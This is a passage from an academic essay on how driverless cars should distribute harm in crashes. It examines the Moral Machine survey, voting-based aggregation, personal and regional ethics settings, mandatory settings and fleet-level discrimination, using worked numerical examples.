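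Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) give a better defence of the second premise in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They argue that moral theories rest on intuitions, usually those of a handful of philosophers with unusual backgrounds, who are open to framing effects too. Excluding everyone else's intuitions therefore risks a "tyranny of the unusual few". They hold that an intuition can give some support to a moral view, and more if people in many cultures share it, but that it loses this support if we trace it to prejudice or bias. They accept that the majority can be wrong, and point out that views almost everybody once held about women and heretics now look like plain prejudice.

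Under those conditions, the argument from agreement supports some survey results much better than others. People favour saving more lives in every version of the question, and no one has traced this preference to a bias. The preference for saving people of high status does not meet the conditions, because many of those who showed it rejected it when they reached the sliders.

### A say in the rules

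The argument from legitimacy can succeed even if the public is a poor judge of ethics:

1. A rule for driverless cars exposes everybody on the road to risk, whether or not they agreed to it.
2. In a democracy, such a rule is legitimate only if the people it affects have a say in it.
3. Surveys give them a say.
4. So the rule ought to follow the surveys.

Himmelreich claims that how to program the cars is a question of social choice, the study of how to turn individuals' preferences into a group decision. Keeling, who thinks that broad acceptance may be necessary but is not sufficient, points out that this holds only if nothing besides people's preferences can affect which rule is right. If killing is worse than letting die, for example, we have a reason to build that difference into cars even if a poll finds that people don't care about it. Keeling accepts that social choice is part of the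 question, as long as we don't treat it as the whole question.

The bioethicist John Harris gives the Moral Machine even less credit. According to Savulescu and colleagues, he calls the work "useless" and finds it "outrageous in the extreme" that citizens or companies might decide who lives and who dies based on mere preference. He is right that liking athletes doesn't justify running over someone else. But visitors to the website were answering a moral question, what the car *should* do, even if many of them probably chose whomever they liked better.

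Harris also needs another way to choose a rule. Moral theory is the obvious candidate, but Savulescu and colleagues reply that the theories disagree. In Switch, a utilitarian says the bystander must turn the trolley, some deontologists say he must not, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. A minister who promised to follow ethical theory could therefore pick a theory that supported a decision he had already made.

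The third step in the argument from legitimacy is the weak one, because having your answer counted in a survey is not the same as having a say. Citizens in a democracy can argue with each other, hear from those who would lose, vote, and remove from office the people who made the rule. As Savulescu and colleagues point out, a law can be legitimate even when most people dislike it, if they had a part in the process that produced it. Visitors to the Moral Machine took part in no such process. They chose to come, could live anywhere, and were not told that their answers might be used to make law for German or Californian roads.

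Even a real vote might not be enough. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu consider referendums on whether patients' responsibility for their own health should affect their care. Such votes look legitimate because everybody can take part, but they often give coarse results that leave out the reasoning behind people's preferences. That criticism applies at least as well to surveys that ask people to click on one of two pictures.

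The argument supports only a weaker conclusion. Officials have a reason to adopt a rule if it matches what the public wants, but other reasons can outweigh this one.

### An automated vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, took the idea of a public say more literally than anyone else. Philosophers have failed for centuries to agree on ethical principles, so they proposed that a car could instead hold a vote among models of real people. Three of them also worked on the Moral Machine article. LaCroix suggests that they moved from describing preferences to automating decisions a month after it came out, but the voting paper first appeared over a year earlier. The system has four steps:

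1. **Collect answers.** The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, about 14 each.
2. **Learn each voter's preferences.** They describe every outcome x with 23 numbers, such as how many women or dogs it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. For each voter, a program estimates a list of weights β, one for each number, that best fits the voter's choices.
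3. **Summarise.** They average all 1.3 million lists into a single list.
4. **Decide.** In a crash, the car scores each outcome it can still bring about using the average weights, and picks the highest.

A voter's weights give each outcome a typical utility, but the model allows for some randomness in people's choices. The probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

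where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two outcomes score the same, the probability is a half. If x scores one point more, it is about 84 per cent.

Noothigattu and colleagues needed a theorem to show that the fourth step amounts to a vote, since it doesn't look much like one. Different voting rules often produce different winners when there are three or more candidates. The theorem uses a condition they call swap-dominance. If option a has a higher typical utility than option b, every ranking with a above b must be at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. They proved that this condition holds in their model, and that the option with the highest score then wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never harms an option because people moved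 it up their rankings. Most familiar rules meet these requirements, so the designers don't have to choose between them. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other kinds of dominance, which pick out the same option.

The theorem applies only after the third step has combined 1.3 million people into one average voter with some random noise. Real populations can split into opposing groups, and the choice of voting rule matters most when they do. Averaging people's weights is itself a way of settling their disagreements, so it needs its own justification.

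Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much the averaging changes the result. With two options, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the modelled voters in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test cases, and with ten options in 95.1 per cent. They call this figure accuracy, but it measures only agreement between two versions of the model. Nobody knows how the actual visitors would have voted on those cases, or which answers were morally right. In a simulation with invented voters, whose true preferences the researchers knew, the learned models led to the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100. The real visitors had made about 14 choices each. Later work improved the models by letting them share information across voters.

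The researchers admit most of this. They say that visitors may have been careless or badly informed, that the data leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, and that using gender and profession at all is contentious. They would hold the vote only when every technical way out has failed and no law covers the case, and they hope that later versions will apply ethical principles first and use the vote only when those don't settle the matter. Some of them have tried the same approach to distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them made up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices correctly about 90 per cent of the time. The case for an automated vote is far better there, because the voters knew the subject and were affected by the results.

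### When the average and the majority disagree

Both the automated vote and the AMCE, the measure that the Moral Machine article reports, are based on averages. An average can favor one option even when most people prefer the other, as a small invented example shows.

Ten people take a survey about pedestrians who are either young or old, and who are crossing either legally or illegally. Six of them always spare whoever is crossing legally, and if that doesn't settle it, they spare the old. The other four always spare the young, and use the law only to break ties. Every pair of pedestrians is equally likely, including identical pairs, which people decide by tossing a coin. The table shows how often each pedestrian survives, in per cent:

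| Pedestrian | Choices of the six | Choices of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Old, legal | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| Young, legal | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Old, illegal | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Young, illegal | 12.5 | 62.5 |

The six spare the young 37.5 per cent of the time on average and the old 62.5 per cent, a difference of −0.25. The four spare the young 75 per cent of the time and the old 25 per cent, a difference of +0.50. For the whole group,

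$$\text{AMCE} = 0.6 \times (-0.25) + 0.4 \times 0.50 = +0.05$$

If we asked the ten about two pedestrians who differ only in age, they would vote six to four for saving the old. Yet a newspaper could report that people prefer to save the young, because the average gives more weight to the four who do. They choose by age whenever the pedestrians' ages differ, while the six do so only when the law doesn't settle the choice. The political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik have made the same point about surveys that ask voters to choose between imaginary candidates.

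The same thing can happen when we average weights. Suppose each of the six gives legal crossing a weight of 2 and youth a weight of −1, while each of the four gives legal crossing 1 and youth 2. The average weight for youth is (6 × −1 + 4 × 2) ÷ 10, or +0.2. If a young person and an old person were both crossing legally, the car would spare the young one, even though six of the ten voters would spare the old one.

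Some people will think this is right, because the four care more. But then we need an argument for counting strength of feeling, and a way of measuring it that people can't exploit. Anyone who knew that the car would use the average could pull the result towards his own view by answering as if nothing else mattered to him. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* leaves such strategic answers to future research, noting that very few voting rules are immune to manipulation when voters may have any preferences.

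None of this shows that the Moral Machine's main results are of this kind. An AMCE of 0.49 for age is much larger than 0.05, and the slider answers also favoured the young. But a designer who wants to follow the majority's preference can't infer it from an AMCE.

### What the public will accept

The remaining argument treats the survey as a forecast:

1. We ought to reduce deaths on the road.
2. Driverless cars will reduce them only if people are willing to use the cars and to share the road with them.
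3. People will reject cars that follow rules they find abhorrent.
4. Surveys show which rules those are.
5. So we ought to take surveys into account when we choose a rule.

The "ought" in the conclusion comes from the first premise, which hardly anyone disputes. The argument doesn't depend on the public being right, because a prejudice predicts behaviour as well as a sound judgment does. Doubts about people's intuitions therefore don't matter much here.

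People's moral judgments can be a poor guide to what they will buy. Bonnefon and colleagues found that most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives. But when asked how likely they were to buy such a car, on a scale up to 100, people gave a median answer of 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers, as Savulescu and colleagues recount. To predict whether people will accept a car, researchers have to ask them that directly or, better still, observe what they do.

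The argument from acceptance could also justify discrimination. Suppose that driving kills 40,000 people a year in some country, and that driverless cars would halve the risk on every trip they took over. With a fair rule for crashes, they take over 60 per cent of trips. With a rule that favours the country's largest ethnic group, they take over 70 per cent, because enough people in that group insist on it. The extra ten percentage points save 2,000 lives a year. Crashes in which the car has to choose between victims are so rare that the biased rule might cause very few deaths. On these figures, the argument supports the biased rule. Some people do have preferences of this kind. Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners and some discriminated by race, class or disability.

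Most of us would refuse, and we can do so without denying that 2,000 lives matter. Governments can change the public's attitude, which the argument treats as fixed. Savulescu and colleagues say that if people are reluctant to buy a more ethical car, the state can offer incentives or even compel them. Many Americans opposed seat belt laws when states began to pass them in the 1980s but later came to accept them. One can also hold that a government may not rank its citizens to make roads safer, however many lives that would save. Anyone who disagrees has to argue openly that the lives saved justify the ranking, because the survey doesn't show that they do.

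The argument works best where several rules are morally permissible. If ethics doesn't settle whether a car should stay in lane or choose at random, a regulator can adopt the rule people find easier to live with, and a survey is a sensible way to identify it.

### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues want a position between obeying the public and ignoring it. Their method, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, adapts Rawls's procedure for a single thinker. Policymakers start with data on what the public thinks and does, compare these data with competing ethical theories, and look for a policy that fits as much of both as possible. They treat public attitudes as evidence and may reject some of them.

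Public attitudes should have little influence where ethicists broadly agree, and much more where people disagree reasonably. This answers Hume's question about the missing premise fairly well, since the principles supply the "ought" and the survey helps to choose between principles that are already defensible.

Social status is an easy case. The main theories all give people equal standing. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally, Kantians appeal to a dignity that everyone shares, and egalitarians want to expose everyone to the same risk. None of these theories gives a car a reason to prefer an executive as such, so the deliberators can set aside the 35-point preference for high status. The number of lives is nearly as easy. Most of the public and several theories favour saving more people, though strict egalitarians might still want to toss a coin.

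Age is harder, and it shows a weakness in the method. A utilitarian may want to spare the young because they have more years to lose, while someone who wants everyone to face equal risk will refuse. That looks like a reasonable disagreement that moral theories don't settle, which is where the method relies most on public opinion. But people's answers about age depend heavily on which options a survey offers them, so researchers can't yet say what the public thinks about it.

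Somebody also has to decide which disagreements are reasonable and which attitudes are mere bias, and a committee could use that power to keep the results it likes. Any method that doesn't simply follow the survey carries this risk, but under this one the committee at least has to give its reasons. It also has to decide which public to consult, since Savulescu and colleagues note that the order of preferences changes between regions. In the Moral Machine's eastern group of countries, for instance, people cared more about sparing law-abiding people than about sparing the young.

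### Whose intuitions?

*What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) takes up this question in a much more ordinary part of driving. A camera system can never identify with certainty what is in front of it. It might assign a patch of the image a 60 per cent probability of being street and a 40 per cent probability of being a dog. Standard software picks the likelier answer, street, which in effect treats every mistake as equally bad. If we decide that missing a dog is twice as bad as seeing one that isn't there, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for answering "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for answering "dog", so the car should act as if there were a dog.

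Somebody has to decide how serious various confusions would be, so the researchers asked the public and collected 5,045 proposals online. Software using the public's proposals detected more of the pedestrians at a dangerous distance than the standard rule did, with almost the same number of false alarms. This is a better use of a survey than most, because hardly anyone would deny that overlooking a person is worse than braking for a shadow.

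But the participants didn't fully understand what they were choosing. Some set high penalties for every kind of mistake, probably hoping to make the car more cautious. Since only the ratios between penalties affect the software's output, this reduced the extra weight on human lives. Passengers and people outside the car also wanted significantly different penalties, as did men and women.

Chan and colleagues see a role for surveys in public deliberation, but they don't recommend programming cars to follow their results. They doubt that we can infer what ought to happen from people's moral intuitions. In their view, designers who follow the intuitions of individuals, or of each region separately, may end up with moral relativism, while designers who follow the intuitions most people share may systematically discriminate against vulnerable minorities.

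The ten people in the invented survey face the same choice. If each owns a car that follows its owner's answers, four of the cars will spare a young pedestrian crossing legally beside an old one, and the other six will kill her. If all the cars follow the majority, all ten will kill her.

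## Individual and regional settings and the charge of relativism

If each of the ten owners chooses for their own car, nobody has to impose an answer on anybody else. A personal ethics setting lets an owner or passenger choose how the car weighs their safety against that of others. The main alternative is a mandatory ethics setting, one rule for distributing harm that the state imposes on all driverless cars.

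### The tunnel problem

The philosopher Jason Millar made the best-known case for choice in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his example, you are riding in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road and quickly approaching a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road, trips, and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

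Unlike most writers, who ask what the car should do, Millar asks who should decide. He thinks the problem has no answer that is correct for everybody, so an engineer who picks one for all customers must do so arbitrarily. For the passenger it is effectively an end-of-life decision, and it is settled in medicine that patients make those decisions themselves, such as whether to have chemotherapy or be resuscitated. A doctor who overrides them is guilty of paternalism, and in Millar's view so is a manufacturer who decides for the passenger.

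He does not want owners to be asked about every decision. Doctors seek explicit consent only when enough is at stake, and designers could use the same test to decide which choices to leave to owners. Asking about every kind of crash would delay a technology that prevents most crashes.

When the Open Roboethics initiative put the tunnel problem to readers, 64 per cent wanted the car to go straight on and kill the child. When asked who should make the decision, 44 per cent said the passenger, 33 per cent said lawmakers and only 12 per cent said the manufacturer. The respondents were volunteers on a robotics website, but their answers suggest that Millar's question is worth asking.

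The medical comparison works well when the person who chooses also bears the harm. A patient who refuses chemotherapy decides about her own body, but no hospital would let her refuse it for another patient. Millar imagines an old woman who would always give up her life for a child, and an animal lover who would rather hit a wall than a deer. Both would bear the harm themselves. The comparison works badly for a passenger who tells the car not to swerve, because the harm then falls on a child who was not asked.

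### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out what such a control might look like and how the law would treat it. Their knob has three positions:

- In altruistic mode, the car sacrifices its passengers whenever that saves other people.
- In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and takes the path with the fewest deaths. If the numbers are equal, it follows a default or chooses at random.
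- In egoistic mode, it always protects its passengers.

A passenger could turn the knob from trip to trip, for example when there is a child on board.

Their legal argument relies on the defence of necessity. Roughly, this defence protects someone who does harm because he has no other way to escape a serious danger he did not cause, as long as the harm is proportionate to the danger. The table shows how it applies to the three situations that Bonnefon and colleagues used in their surveys.

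| The car must kill | A human driver stays on course | A manufacturer programs the car to stay on course | A passenger sets the knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| several pedestrians or one passer-by | Defensible, as letting people die rather than killing | Doubtful | The knob has no effect, and the car minimises deaths |
| one pedestrian or its passenger | Necessity applies | Depends on the country | Necessity may cover egoistic mode |
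| several pedestrians or its passenger | Necessity applies | Indefensible anywhere | Necessity may cover egoistic mode |

The manufacturer does worst because nobody at the company is in danger. If the passenger chooses, the person deciding is again the one whose life is at stake. He might still have to pay compensation, and insurers would presumably charge egoists more.

This would suit manufacturers, but it is a doubtful use of the defence. We excuse a driver who saves himself partly because we can't expect heroism from somebody with half a second to act. A passenger who sets a knob before the journey is in no danger and has time to think. Contissa and colleagues accept elsewhere that timing matters. They say the passenger can't rely on the distinction between killing and letting die, because he made his choice in advance. It is hard to see why choosing in advance should rule out that defence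 but not the other.

Since real cars deal in probabilities, they also describe a knob that turns continuously. It gives the passenger's life a weight x and other people's lives a weight of 1 − x, and the car multiplies each weight by the probability of death. At x = 0.6, the passenger counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian. Say that swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger and going straight on has a 90 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian:

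$$\text{swerve: } 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30 \qquad\qquad \text{go straight on: } 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

The car swerves because 0.30 is the lower score. If the pedestrian's risk is 70 per cent instead, going straight on scores 0.28, so the car hits him, although an impartial car would have swerved.

At x = 0.95, the car would go straight on and certainly kill the pedestrian rather than expose its passenger to a 10 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system should allow this. They want legislators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and they would hold manufacturers liable for a knob that allows more. So even the knob's inventors need one rule that applies to everybody, a limit on how far the knob can turn.

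There is also a practical difficulty. Many of today's driverless cars are taxis, and two strangers sharing one may want different settings.

### What relativism means here

Chan and colleagues see a danger of moral relativism in such settings, but people use "relativism" for several things. Descriptive relativism is the claim that people and cultures disagree about morality, which one can accept while thinking that some of them are mistaken. Metaethical relativism, which is what philosophers usually mean by moral relativism, holds that a moral judgment is right only relative to a person or a culture, with no standard beyond them. Tolerance is a policy of letting people act on their own judgment within limits, and it doesn't require any view about what makes judgments right.

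The objection to personal settings seems to run like this:

1. If owners choose, two cars in identical crashes may do opposite things, both with society's permission.
2. If society permits both, it accepts that each is right for its owner.
3. So a society with personal settings accepts metaethical relativism.

The argument depends on its second premise, which is false as a general claim. Most countries let people cheat on their spouses, and some let them disinherit their children. Few legislators think that legal permission makes either act right. They may think that enforcing a ban would be intrusive, or that officials would often misjudge cases.

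Millar's own argument isn't relativist either. He says that designers should not impose their answers on passengers, and he evidently means all designers, including any from a culture that favors paternalism. Bernard Williams made a similar point in 1972 about people who infer from relativism that we must never interfere with other societies. They apply this moral judgment to every society.

Perhaps both the selfish and the altruistic setting are permissible. Thomson held that the bystander may turn the trolley onto himself but isn't morally required to. If passengers have the same freedom, they may choose either setting under a single standard that holds for everyone. Likewise, two fathers at a fire who each rescue their own daughter first save different children for the same reason.

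That freedom may not extend to the tunnel case, though, because running a child over is different from declining to die for her. The defence of necessity doesn't settle the matter, because in many legal systems it can merely excuse an act, and we often excuse people for things they ought not to have done.

The premise fails, but tolerance is much harder to defend for cars than for cats' homes. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force people to do something against their will only to prevent harm to others, and an egoistic setting harms others. Bracanović gives the example of a pizza delivery in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. I use the delivery driver to get my dinner, and he uses me to earn his wages. I can reasonably presume that he agrees to this, but not that he agrees to let my car run him over to avoid crashing into a lorry.

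A state that approves cars with owner-chosen ethical settings does more than leave people alone. Suppose an egoistic car kills a pedestrian whom a neighbour's impartial car would have spared. When her family ask why she died, officials can only point to the owner's preference. The officials need not believe the owner was right, but if they think he was wrong, they have knowingly let him wrong her. The family's complaint is then about injustice, whatever anyone thinks about relativism.

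Turning the knob towards altruism raises fewer problems. A passenger who chooses altruistic mode gives up protection he could have kept, much as a patient does who refuses treatment. A regulator could allow every setting from impartial to altruistic and none on the egoistic side, at least for people travelling alone, since a child in the back seat hasn't agreed to the added risk.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

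Probably few owners would want such a one-way knob. Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in 2015. In the first, participants rated the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. But approval depended heavily on how many people would be saved. In the second survey, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, which is the trade-off in the tunnel.

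People were less enthusiastic about a car that minimises casualties when it would be their own. The median of 19 for buying one came from people who had imagined a relative sitting beside them. In the next survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming cars. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

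Participants didn't want the government to solve the problem with a law enforcing the sacrifice. Even for a car that could save ten people, their average agreement with such a law was only about 40 out of 100. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

The participants earned 25 cents each for answering questions about cars they couldn't buy, and the researchers warn that attitudes at the start of a new public issue may not last. Still, the answers fit a familiar pattern in which people want others to have the public-spirited car.

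### The case for a mandatory setting

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that this pattern is a reason not to let people choose their own settings. They say that people who choose their own end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does what is best for himself and everyone is worse off.

Pan (2022) presents their example in *Autonomous cars*. Three people are in two cars, one alone and two together, and each is equally likely to be the one who is alone. To fill in the details, suppose the cars meet on a mountain road and one of them must go over the edge. Only one car still has time to act, and it is equally likely to be either. If cars minimise harm, only the person who is alone dies. If they protect their own occupants, one or two people die with equal probability, an average of 1.5 deaths.

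Suppose that six in every million people get into a crash like this each year. The table shows what happens to you depending on which setting you and everyone else have.

| Where you are | Car that can act | Chance per million | All minimise harm | All protect occupants | Only you protect | Only you minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Yours | 1 | die | live | live | die |
| Alone | The other | 1 | die | die | die | die |
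| With somebody | Yours | 2 | live | live | live | live |
| With somebody | The other | 2 | live | die | live | die |
| Your risk of death per million | | | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Whatever other people choose, you are safer if your car protects you. Your risk falls from 2 to 1 if everyone else minimises harm, and from 4 to 3 if everyone else protects themselves. The same is true for everybody, so people who care only about their own risk will all choose protection and face a risk of 3, instead of the 2 they would face if they all minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller expect that even people who start with a moral setting will switch once they notice that others are taking advantage of them. They conclude that the state has to require all cars to minimise the harm for everyone affected.

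The argument for a mandatory setting assumes that people don't know how they will be travelling. Somebody who always drives alone has a risk of 6 per million if all cars minimise harm, because he always dies in such a crash, and only 3 per million if all cars protect their occupants. Somebody who always travels with a companion has a risk of 0 under the first rule and 3 per million under the second. The mandatory setting is therefore not in the lone commuter's interest. We can reply that a fair rule is one people would accept without knowing how they travel, and Gogoll and Müller do reach their rule through an imagined contract. But a lone commuter who thinks only of his own safety could reject this appeal to fairness.

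The gain is also small enough that other effects could outweigh it. Suppose driving yourself carries a yearly risk of death of 100 in a million and a driverless car halves it. If the mandatory setting persuaded just 2 people in 100 to keep driving themselves, the extra deaths would cancel the benefit of going from 3 to 2. Bonnefon and colleagues worry about this effect, and the fall from 59 to 21 suggests it could happen.

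Bracanović objects on principle that a mandatory setting takes a moral decision away from people when it matters most. He quotes a German government commission that thought the state would be acting very paternalistically. The term fits poorly, because paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good, and a rule that stops my car from killing you to save me is for your good. The charge is fair only where the rule stops me from taking a risk I want to take for someone else's sake.

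He also thinks that any rule which sacrifices one person to save several uses that person merely as a means. To show that machines aren't the problem, he imagines a committee that can freeze time during a crash and deliberate for as long as it likes. He argues that even this committee would have no right to pick a victim without asking that person. But he treats every killing like the push in Footbridge. A car that swerves away from three people and hits a fourth doesn't use the fourth to save them, just as the bystander in Switch doesn't use the workman. Someone who thinks swerving is wrong needs a different reason.

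Utilitarians may also have doubts, because a practice that saves lives can frighten people. In an example Bracanović borrows from Peter Singer, scientists kidnap people from parks for lethal experiments, and everyone becomes afraid of parks. A rule that lowers everyone's risk seems less alarming, though people's fears do not always match their actual risk.

Bracanović would give cars no ethics setting, meaning no rule for choosing one life over another. This avoids many difficulties, but the car in the tunnel problem will still do something. If the manufacturer builds it to brake and stay in its lane, every car of that design will kill the child in that situation, so the manufacturer has adopted one rule for everyone without calling it an ethics setting.

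### Three groups of countries

A compromise would be to let each country choose its own mandatory setting. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 Moral Machine users and sorted them by how similar their preferences were. They found three large groups:

- a Western one, with North America and many European countries;
- an Eastern one, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
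- a Southern one, with Latin America, France, and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern group than elsewhere, and much stronger in the Southern group. The Southern group also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three groups gave about equal weight to whether a pedestrian was crossing legally.

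The grouping of countries supports descriptive relativism less than it might seem to. Before sorting the countries, the researchers rescaled each preference by how much countries varied on it. This is a sensible way to find groups, but it makes small differences count as much as large ones. A country can score low on sparing the young even if its users spared them most of the time. In nearly all countries, for example, users favoured women, and the countries differed mainly in how strongly.

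Some of the differences between countries also have explanations that should make us reluctant to program them into cars. The preference for sparing high-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A metaethical relativist who ties moral truth to culture would apparently have to say that cars in a very unequal country ought to favour executives, and that they would have less reason to if the country became more equal. Awad and colleagues make no such claim, and they leave policymakers to decide whether to follow public preferences.

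Other differences could justify different rules without relativism. Users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. Where hardly anyone obeys traffic lights, crossing on red is less reckless and drivers have more reason to expect it. The same principle, that people should take reasonable care, then requires different behaviour from pedestrians in Lagos and in Zurich.

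We can test a regional setting by considering a car that crosses a border. Germany belongs to the Western group and France to the Southern one, so a car that followed local preferences would become less inclined to favour women when it crossed the Rhine from Strasbourg to Kehl. Its speed limit would change there too, but that makes sense because people on the German side expect traffic to follow German limits and plan accordingly, whereas nobody plans around how strongly cars favour women. If the setting instead followed the country where the car is registered, cars from the two countries would treat the same pedestrian differently on the same street, and she would have no way of telling which was which.

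### What owners can set today

No manufacturer is known to sell a car with an ethical knob. The nearest thing on the market is a set of driving styles in Tesla's driver assistance system. A human has to watch the road and be ready to take over, so it does not make the car driverless. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of its American owner's manual, lists five speed profiles:

| Profile | What the car does |
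|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
| Standard | drives at normal speed and follows the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | drives faster still, with frequent lane changes |

None of these profiles contains an instruction about whom to hit, and each affects the whole journey instead of one moment that will probably never come. Tesla also leaves the responsibility with the driver. According to its release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5* reproduces, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed, and drivers must control the speed at all times. Police also seem to hold drivers responsible, since TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that drivers have received speeding tickets while the system was on.

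Regulators have let drivers choose a style from Tesla's driving profiles but objected when a style breaks rules that protect others, much as Mill might have wanted. An earlier version offered Chill, Average and Assertive, and according to InsideEVs the last two let the car roll through stops illegally. Tesla removed the rolling stops in a recall in early 2022, after meetings with the American regulator.

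The options already differ by region. When The Driven tested the Australian version in June 2026, it could choose between four profiles, which did not include Mad Max. In Europe, people who had ridden in the cars reported a maximum speed and an adjustable offset instead of profiles, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet*. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about its European application, includes a request to let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic. The Finnish agency Traficom notes that adapting to traffic when the detected limit is uncertain departs from current legislation. The Dutch authority's approval of the system in April 2026 covered only the Netherlands, and a car would probably have to switch it off on leaving the country, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*.

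Such a system struggles to follow local rules even when nobody has asked it to hurry. In *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, Landymore (2026) reports that a Belgian road safety group tested it in 30 km/h zones, and the car averaged 44 km/h in 55 per cent of them. It also repeatedly tried to overtake on streets where cyclists have priority and overtaking them is illegal.

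Speed settings do resemble the egoistic end of the knob in one way, because the people in the car save time while people outside it bear much of the risk. If a child steps out just far enough ahead for a car at 30 km/h to stop, a car at 44 km/h that brakes equally hard from the same point will hit her at √(44² − 30²), or about 32 km/h.

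## Majority preferences and discrimination

If every car followed one rule chosen by the majority, the pedestrian in Kehl would no longer have to guess which setting an approaching car uses. But the same kinds of people would lose out in every crash. Chan and colleagues fear that this would amount to systematic discrimination. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as discrimination.

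### Direct, indirect and structural discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating somebody worse because of a personal feature such as sex, race or age. A car discriminates directly if it swerves away from a man and into a woman because she is a woman.

A rule discriminates indirectly if it doesn't mention a feature such as ethnicity but puts people who have it at a disadvantage without a good enough justification. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Automated Vehicles & Discrimination* (2020) summarises an example discussed at a workshop in York held for a British government unit. A driverless taxi avoids a neighbourhood with a lot of vandalism, where many people from an ethnic minority live. Its software contains nothing about ethnicity, but the residents find it harder to get a ride. The courts would have to decide whether the vandalism justifies this.

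Structural discrimination results from the way many decisions and institutions fit together, even if each decision looks reasonable and nobody intends the outcome. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of cars that favour their occupants. Manufacturers want to please their customers, and customers want to be safe, so people outside the cars end up with more of the risk. Many of them may be unable to afford to ride in one. Liu doubts that the law would protect them, since access to a driverless car is not an innate characteristic.

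### The case against following the majority

Let A and B be two groups of people.

1. When a car must hit either an A or a B, most people would spare the A.
2. A fleet that follows the majority spares the A in every such case.
3. So Bs bear more risk than As.
4. The difference between As and Bs does not justify the extra risk.
5. So the fleet discriminates against Bs.

The first premise fits several groups in the Moral Machine, whose visitors tended to spare women, the young and people of high status. The Bs don't have to be a minority, since men are about half the population and a majority that includes many men could vote to spare women.

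Driverless cars differ from human drivers on the second premise. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would spare an A over a B, and that 100 such conflicts occur. The table compares drivers who act on their own judgment with two kinds of fleet.

| Who decides | As harmed | Bs harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different drivers | 40 | 60 |
| A fleet that follows the majority | 0 | 100 |
| A fleet that chooses at random | 50 | 50 |

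By following the majority, the fleet turns a moderate preference into an absolute one, and the effect is largest where the public is most divided. If 51 per cent of people would spare the A, the number of Bs harmed in every 100 such collisions rises from 51 to 100, but if 95 per cent would, it rises only from 95 to 100.

A designer could avoid this by having each car spare the A with a probability of 60 per cent, which would reproduce the pattern among human drivers. But Bs would still be harmed one and a half times as often as As, and if the difference between the groups is irrelevant, Bs could fairly object to that too.

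Liu describes several ways separate decisions can turn into a pattern. A manufacturer can install the same code in every car, or cars of one brand can share a strategy that has worked for one of them. Even cars that never communicate may learn to behave alike if they pursue similar goals under similar conditions.

Liu admits that the comparison with human drivers is somewhat idealised, because people rarely decide anything in the last half-second before a crash. If they react blindly, they harm As and Bs about equally often, which makes the fleet's rule look worse.

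A defender of the fleet could reply that driverless cars will have fewer crashes. If they cut the number of conflicts from 100 to 30, following the majority harms 30 Bs, half as many as the human drivers did, so even the Bs are better off. But the same fleet could choose at random and harm 15 people from each group. Bs can welcome the safer cars and still ask why they should bear all the remaining harm.

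### Does repetition make it wrong?

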